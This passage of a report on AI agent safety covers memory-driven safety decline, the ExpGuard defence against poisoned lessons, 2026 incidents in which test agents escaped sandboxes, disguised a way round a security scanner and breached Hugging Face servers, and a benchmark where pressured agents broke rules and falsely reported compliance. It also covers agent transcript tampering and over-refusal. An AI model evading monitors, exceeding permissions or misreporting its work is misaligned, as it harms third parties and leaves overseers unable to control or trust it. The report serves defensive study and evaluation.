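This practically rules out length as the cause. The way the prompt presents the lessons could still be the cause, because the replacement text also removed the statement that they may help solve the task. Retrieving more lessons at once also made agents less safe. That fits the proposed cause, but it could also result from giving that part of the prompt more weight.

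The researchers then measured how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output. For each attention head, the part of a model that determines how much one token draws on another, they calculated

I = Aᵀ ⊙ |∂L/∂A|,

where A holds the attention weights, L is the prediction loss and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A token scores highly if the model attends to it and a change in that attention would alter the loss. Lessons kept a strong influence through the model's later layers, while the replacement instructions did not. But the absolute value removes the direction of the effect, so the measure can't show whether the lessons pushed the model towards harm.

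Changing what the lessons say is the best test of the explanation. In a further experiment, agents also learned from 50 harmful tasks. Some stored only successful completions, some only refusals, and others both. Storing completions made attacks more successful, whereas storing refusals largely prevented the rise. All these lessons entered the prompt in the same way, so their content must matter. This result and the length test make a bias towards acting the most convincing explanation for much of the decline, though not for the cases in which the agent simply became more competent.

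However, agents that stored refusals completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. In the household tests, storing both refusals and completions gave results between those of storing only one or the other.

The researchers decided by hand which kinds of lessons each agent kept. In deployment, that decision might be made by a judge that checks only whether the agent did what the user asked. Such a judge could label a correct refusal as a failure, and ReasoningBank would then write a lesson on how to avoid such refusals.

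### Why Safactory's skills had the opposite effect

Lessons from past runs made Safactory's agent look much safer, with the share of risk-free desktop runs rising from 32% to 71%. At least three differences could reconcile this with the declines above.

One difference between the experiments is where the lessons came from. SE-Agent learned from bug fixes, and Zhao and colleagues' main experiments used only harmless tasks. Safactory's skills may have come from runs with hazards like those in the test. If so, they could describe dangers the agent was about to meet.

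The advice in the lessons probably differed too. A skill for checking the address of a login page should make an agent safer, while a skill for filling in the form quickly may make it less safe. The refusal experiment shows that one memory system can have both effects.

Finally, Safactory's result doesn't include a task-completion rate. SE-Agent became more capable as it became less safe, and agents that stored refusals became safer but less useful. Part of Safactory's safety improvement may also have come with a loss of usefulness.

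The results are therefore compatible. To compare them properly, researchers would have to give one model both kinds of lessons, test it on unfamiliar hazards and report safety and task completion together. Ideally, they would also include runs in which the agent notices a hazard and still finishes the job. Zhao and colleagues didn't test such lessons separately, but similar runs helped keep Kang and colleagues' trained desktop agent useful.

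### Simple repairs

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each of the four routes:

| What changed | Repair | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training on 1,000 safe examples | Safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75% | Still less safe than before self-training |
| Memory | A statement that memories are only for reference | Successful malware requests fell from 20.6% to 13.1% | 0.6% succeeded without memory |
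| Tools | An instruction to assess code before using it | Qwen3-235B's refusals of malicious code rose from 7.3% to 69.0% | Nearly a third still got through |
| Workflow | A safety instruction where the agent picks an answer | Successful malware requests fell from 83.1% to 77.5% | 54.4% succeeded with the original workflow |

The statement about memories is the most attractive of these because it adds almost no overhead and left the SWE-bench score at 60%. It also cut unsafe responses in the refund-style cases from 71.8% to 51.4%, but an agent that is unsafe about half the time is still unusable for such work.

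The safety instruction for workflows has a different weakness, which is that a developer has to know which step needs it, and the optimiser may produce a new step the next time it runs.

### ExpGuard

ExpGuard (Chen et al., November 2026) checks each lesson when the agent retrieves it, mainly to defend against lessons that an attacker has planted or altered. For example, a note in an agent's memory might define routine cleanup as emptying the whole workspace. If a lesson repeats this definition, the agent may delete a later user's project when asked to remove only temporary files.

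ExpGuard stores each lesson with the run, actions and observations it came from. When a lesson is retrieved, ExpGuard builds a graph that connects it to those events, the files they involved and the current task. A trained network uses this graph to estimate how likely the lesson is to help an attack succeed and how likely it is to make the agent fail its legitimate task.

To produce training examples, the researchers ran the agent twice from the same snapshot. One run used the original lesson, and the other used a version with the lesson's instructions reworded as neutral descriptions. They labelled a lesson an attack risk if the attack succeeded only with the original, and a task risk if the agent completed its task only with the neutral version. They repeated each pair of runs three times and took the majority result.

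When either probability reaches a threshold, a language model rewrites the lesson and ExpGuard scores it again. If three rewrites don't bring the risk down, the agent never sees the lesson. In one test, a lesson included the step of sending complete invoice records to an outside address before reconciling them. The rewrite removed that step and kept the useful advice about reconciling invoices.

Chen and colleagues tested ExpGuard against three kinds of attack on three benchmarks. Without a defence, 45% to 72% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9% to 27% with ExpGuard. Agents also completed 22 to 46 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks with ExpGuard. It did better than four other defences for every combination of attack and benchmark, although its lead over the next best was sometimes small. For example, 26.5% of delayed attacks on AppWorld succeeded with ExpGuard, compared with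 29.1% with the next best defence.

These scores may be slightly too high. The researchers say they chose the thresholds using separate validation data, but the chosen values are exactly those that gave the highest task completion in the reported tests. If the test results influenced the choice, performance on new tasks would probably be a little worse.

Many of ExpGuard's warnings are false alarms. When set to flag 10% of harmless lessons, it caught 69% to 76% of risky ones. In one test, about 7% of lessons were risky and ExpGuard caught 71% of them, so roughly two of every three lessons it flagged were harmless. A false alarm usually leads to a rewrite rather than a deletion, which limits the damage. When the threshold was set to zero, so that everything was withheld, no attack succeeded, but agents completed only 11% to 13% of their tasks.

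On average, ExpGuard added 9.7 seconds and about 1,600 tokens to each task. That is less than the two defences that use a language model to examine every lesson, but more than simple filters, which took under 2 seconds. These figures exclude training. The three online benchmarks supplied about 5,300 labelled training examples. At six runs per example, that would be about 32,000 runs, though each run starts from a snapshot rather than the beginning of a task.

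### What screening single lessons misses

Chen and colleagues tested ExpGuard only on corrupted lessons, so it's unclear whether it would prevent the decline that Zhao and colleagues found. Knowing where each lesson came from would help little in that case, because every lesson came from a legitimate run of a harmless task.

The training labels would also be unreliable for such a small effect. Suppose a harmless lesson raises the chance that the agent obeys a harmful request from 37% to 50%, as GPT-4o's average did on BrowserART. If all runs are independent, a majority vote over three pairs would label this lesson an attack risk 24% of the time, and a lesson with no effect 14% of the time. The network would have to learn the difference from very noisy data, and rejecting every lesson that encourages action would defeat the purpose of having a memory.

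ExpGuard also works only when the agent explicitly retrieves a lesson. A memory file that the harness loads at the start of every session would bypass it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

A developer can catch some of what ExpGuard misses by testing the memory as a whole. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests before any change the agent makes to itself goes live, and keeping every version of the agent so that an earlier one can be restored. The malware test would have exposed SE-Agent's decline immediately, but detecting smaller declines takes more test cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the average 12-point rise on BrowserART, a developer would need about 260 independent harmful requests for each version of the memory. Detecting the 3-point rise on Agent-SafetyBench with the same probability would take well over 3,000 per version. The tests would also have to include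 harmless tasks, because a memory full of refusals could pass the safety tests while making the agent much less useful.

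## Test and deployment incidents of 2026

A safety test can catch only the failures that its designers give the agent a chance to commit. In 2026, during ordinary internal use, OpenAI found dangerous behaviour that its tests had missed. That year, agents from several companies also attacked real systems during tests. The companies took between ten days and several months to disclose these incidents. In the best-documented case, many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. In a later experiment, agents broke more rules when their instructions pushed them to finish.

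### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and gave its own staff limited, monitored access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong during that use.

One task used the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest on which METR tested its expenditure horizon. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed the contest's instructions. The sandbox was meant to block this. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour looking for a way out and found one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it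 and six later record entries cited it, which restoring a snapshot could not undo.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised its next one. It stated, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the scanner. A filter that checks one action at a time can easily miss such a plan.

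OpenAI paused access and made four changes, which belong to different links of the loop:

| Change | Link |
|---|---|
| New tests based on the observed failures | Test again |
| Training to remember instructions during long runs | Change the agent |
| A monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the run | Judge, while the agent is still working |
| Better tools for users to inspect actions and interventions | Record |

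OpenAI then tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

OpenAI doesn't say how many actions the safeguards caught or missed, and the model may not have repeated its misbehaviour in every replay. A small number of replays can show that a repair helps, but not that few failures remain. For example, suppose the model misbehaved in 6 of 20 replays and the monitor caught all six. A monitor that catches only 61% of such actions would still catch all six about 5% of the time, since 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05.

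The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed action was a command to stop every process the agent had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. In another case, the agent tried without good reason to access other employees' machines, and failed. These incidents did little harm, but a developer trying to predict the next one should also consider what the agent attempted.

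### How OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it realised that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

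OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it hadn't applied its production safeguards to these evaluations. It also hadn't run the monitors that read models' reasoning, which it already used for most internal coding agents. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Testing without safeguards is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but it makes the test more dangerous than ordinary use.

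There were warnings before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, the security team began responding to an outage that agents had caused, but the response leaders didn't know how significant the messages were. They repaired the affected service, and the evaluations resumed.

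Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The software developer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

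OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from this investigation, so a new kind of incident might take longer to detect.

### Delays in discovery and disclosure

Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar problems. According to Axios, both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces Anthropic's cases to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The dates in the last two rows below are provisional, and where only the month is available, the delay is given as a range.

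| Incident | Happened | Developer recognised it | Disclosed | Delay from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Test of Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Confirmed in September | 93–152 days |
| Australian Medicare portal, involving OpenAI | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |

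OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the Medicare incident and another 10 to 40 days to report it. In the Hugging Face case, it took nine days to recognise that the agents were its own and one more to tell the public. Measured from the warnings in late May, that recognition took about eight weeks.

These delays probably understate the problem, because the table can't include incidents that nobody has found or disclosed. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over its agents but had publicly reported only 27. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, no court has tested the allegations, and the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

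Disclosure also depends on what a company counts as an incident. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, but it considered its agents' activity on a wiki another example of misalignment it had already described, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. CTech reports that OpenAI discussed the wiki case publicly only after Reuters reported it. The company now says its disclosure practices need to expand.

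California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent was escaping its sandbox, but let the run continue for another two hours. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the allegation is true and the alert was in that category, the response took about four times as long as the rules allowed.

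Outside investigators haven't fully examined why the early warnings failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine only the period 7–13 July. METR has since called for independent investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

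### Scoring tasks that agents can't solve

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Hugging Face's investigators, who worked from a reconstruction of the agents' actions, had believed the agents were seeking reference solutions. The METR and Redwood team could also read the agents' reasoning.

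Many agents had already obtained the expected answers by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they got those answers. It didn't, so the attack gained them no points. A tester therefore has to consider what agents are likely to believe about the scorer as well as what it does.

Checking an agent's method is still sensible, but it gives the agent a reason to falsify the evidence. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues reviewed showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of transcripts contained small, successful falsifications. This threatens the loop's recording link, because a judge or trainer that relies on a false record will learn the wrong lesson. Harnesses should therefore keep logs where agents can't alter them. t3n's *Sicherheitsvorfall bei OpenAI* (2026) reports two later incidents in which OpenAI's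 agents tried to weaken the systems monitoring them.

The evaluation also had many tasks that may have been impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors point out that an agent got the same failing grade whether it admitted failure or was caught cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports that Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour.

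A simple model shows why equal grades are a problem. Suppose apparent success earns 1, an honest stop earns s, detected cheating earns −c, and cheating goes undetected with probability q. Stopping is the better choice when

s > q − (1 − q)c.

If s and c are both zero, cheating has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of escaping detection. With c = 1 and q = 0.2, cheating has an expected score of −0.6, so stopping is better even if it earns nothing. With q = 0.6, cheating has an expected score of 0.2, so stopping honestly is better only if it earns more than 0.2.

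But if agents earn a reward every time they stop, they may abandon hard tasks they could have solved, much as Composer put off risky edits by asking needless questions. One solution is to mix solvable tasks with tasks known to be impossible, and reward stopping only on the impossible ones. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary.

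### What happens when agents are told to finish

The Hugging Face agents had reduced safeguards, very long runs and a way to communicate, so we can't tell from the incident how much the pressure to finish contributed. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this pressure in a controlled experiment.

The evaluation uses seven fictional organisations, including a retailer, a health system and a university, with internal documents, chat and work tools. In each of 97 scenarios, a user gives the agent an ordinary job and leaves, but the agent can't finish without breaking a rule. For example, it may have to pay out a research grant that has only one of the two required signatures. Nobody is available to approve an exception, so the agent should do what it can, stop and report back.

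The scenarios cover unauthorised transactions, data leaks, destructive actions, disruption of other people's work, weakened security, unauthorised messages and bypassed restrictions. A program checks whether the agent changed something it should have left alone.

In one version of each scenario, the rule is in an internal document that the task refers to, and in another, the user states it in the request. The researchers ran both versions with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of standing instructions to complete the work, a one-sentence instruction not to stop until the job was fully done, and up to six automatic re-prompts if the agent stopped early. Each re-prompt included a statement that it didn't come from the user.

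The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model broke the rule, without and then with pressure:

| Model | Rule in a document | Rule stated by the user |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9 → 89.7 | 12.9 → 15.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59.8 → 82.0 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 → 80.9 | 1.5 → 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.9 → 79.9 | 17.0 → 23.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.3 → 76.3 | 5.2 → 14.9 |
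| Gemma 4 12B | 50.0 → 72.2 | 5.2 → 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7 → 14.4 | 0.5 → 1.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 6.2 → 13.9 | 1.5 → 7.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.1 → 6.7 | 0.0 → 0.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.6 → 5.2 | 0.5 → 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1 → 1.5 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Average | 32.2 → 43.6 | 4.7 → 8.5 |

Pressure raised violations in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Half of the extra violations came before any re-prompt, so the opening instructions alone had an effect. When the harness sent only a notice, with no instruction to continue, violations hardly changed, but those runs had a median of 24 tool calls, compared with 41 under pressure. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being told to finish from that of working longer and having more chances to break a rule.

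Whether the rule appeared in the user's request or in a document affected violations even more than the pressure did. Agents seldom overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, its text had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used a work tool. Some of the gap may arise because the user's request also identified the items the rule covered, while in the document version the agent had to work this out.

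Over a third of the 178 violations that occurred only under pressure may reflect carelessness rather than a decision to override the rule. A language model classified them and attributed 37 to tests or mistakes, and another 29 to misidentified items or bulk commands that included the protected item.

An agent can follow rules without being too cautious to work. GLM 5.3 broke at most 1% of the rules, yet it took the kind of action they prohibited in 94.3% of control runs where that action was allowed. gpt-oss-20b used no work tool in 19% of the document runs without pressure, so some of its compliance was inactivity.

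The agents' reports of their actions were unreliable. After the 178 violations, the agents falsely claimed compliance in 60 reports and disclosed the violation in only 67.

Lee and colleagues tested only open models in one harness, with one run per task and condition. None of these models was trained specifically for long runs, as OpenAI's was, so the rates may be quite different for models that were.

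### Checks before and after release

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, propose checks for organisations that want to use agents in important work:

| Stage | Checks |
|---|---|
| Before release | Record full trajectories; identify likely failures with experts; set acceptance criteria; test the whole workflow in a close copy of production; plan human review and rollback |
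| Early use | Set alerts for unusual trajectories; match user complaints to the runs behind them; try to correct failing runs |
| Long-term use | Turn past runs into reusable lessons; report how thoroughly the tests cover the agent's behaviour |

This list is sensible, but it treats testing mainly as a way to find danger, and tests can also cause harm. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so isolation, monitoring and a person with authority to stop the run need to be in place before the first test. Organisations may have to build much of this themselves. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements.

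Acceptance criteria should state how many runs are required. To show with 95% confidence that serious violations occur in fewer than 1% of runs, a developer needs 299 independent runs without one. For a limit of one in 10,000, the number is about 30,000. Few developers can complete that many long runs, so some rare failures will appear only after release. Developers therefore have good reason to begin with a small group of users and keep the ability to stop the release.

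When a run fails, the harness should first check why the agent stopped, and ask a person for any missing approval. Huo and colleagues suggest trying to recover a failed run before rolling back or escalating, for example by having the agent reflect on its error and retry. That suits an ordinary mistake, but not an agent that stopped because it lacks permission. Telling that agent to try again would apply the kind of pressure that increased violations in *Unfinished-Bench*.

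The checklist also needs a rule for passing on warnings. OpenAI couldn't have identified Hugging Face as a target from its late-May observations, but if the people handling the July outage had known about those observations, they would have had a reason to keep the evaluations paused.
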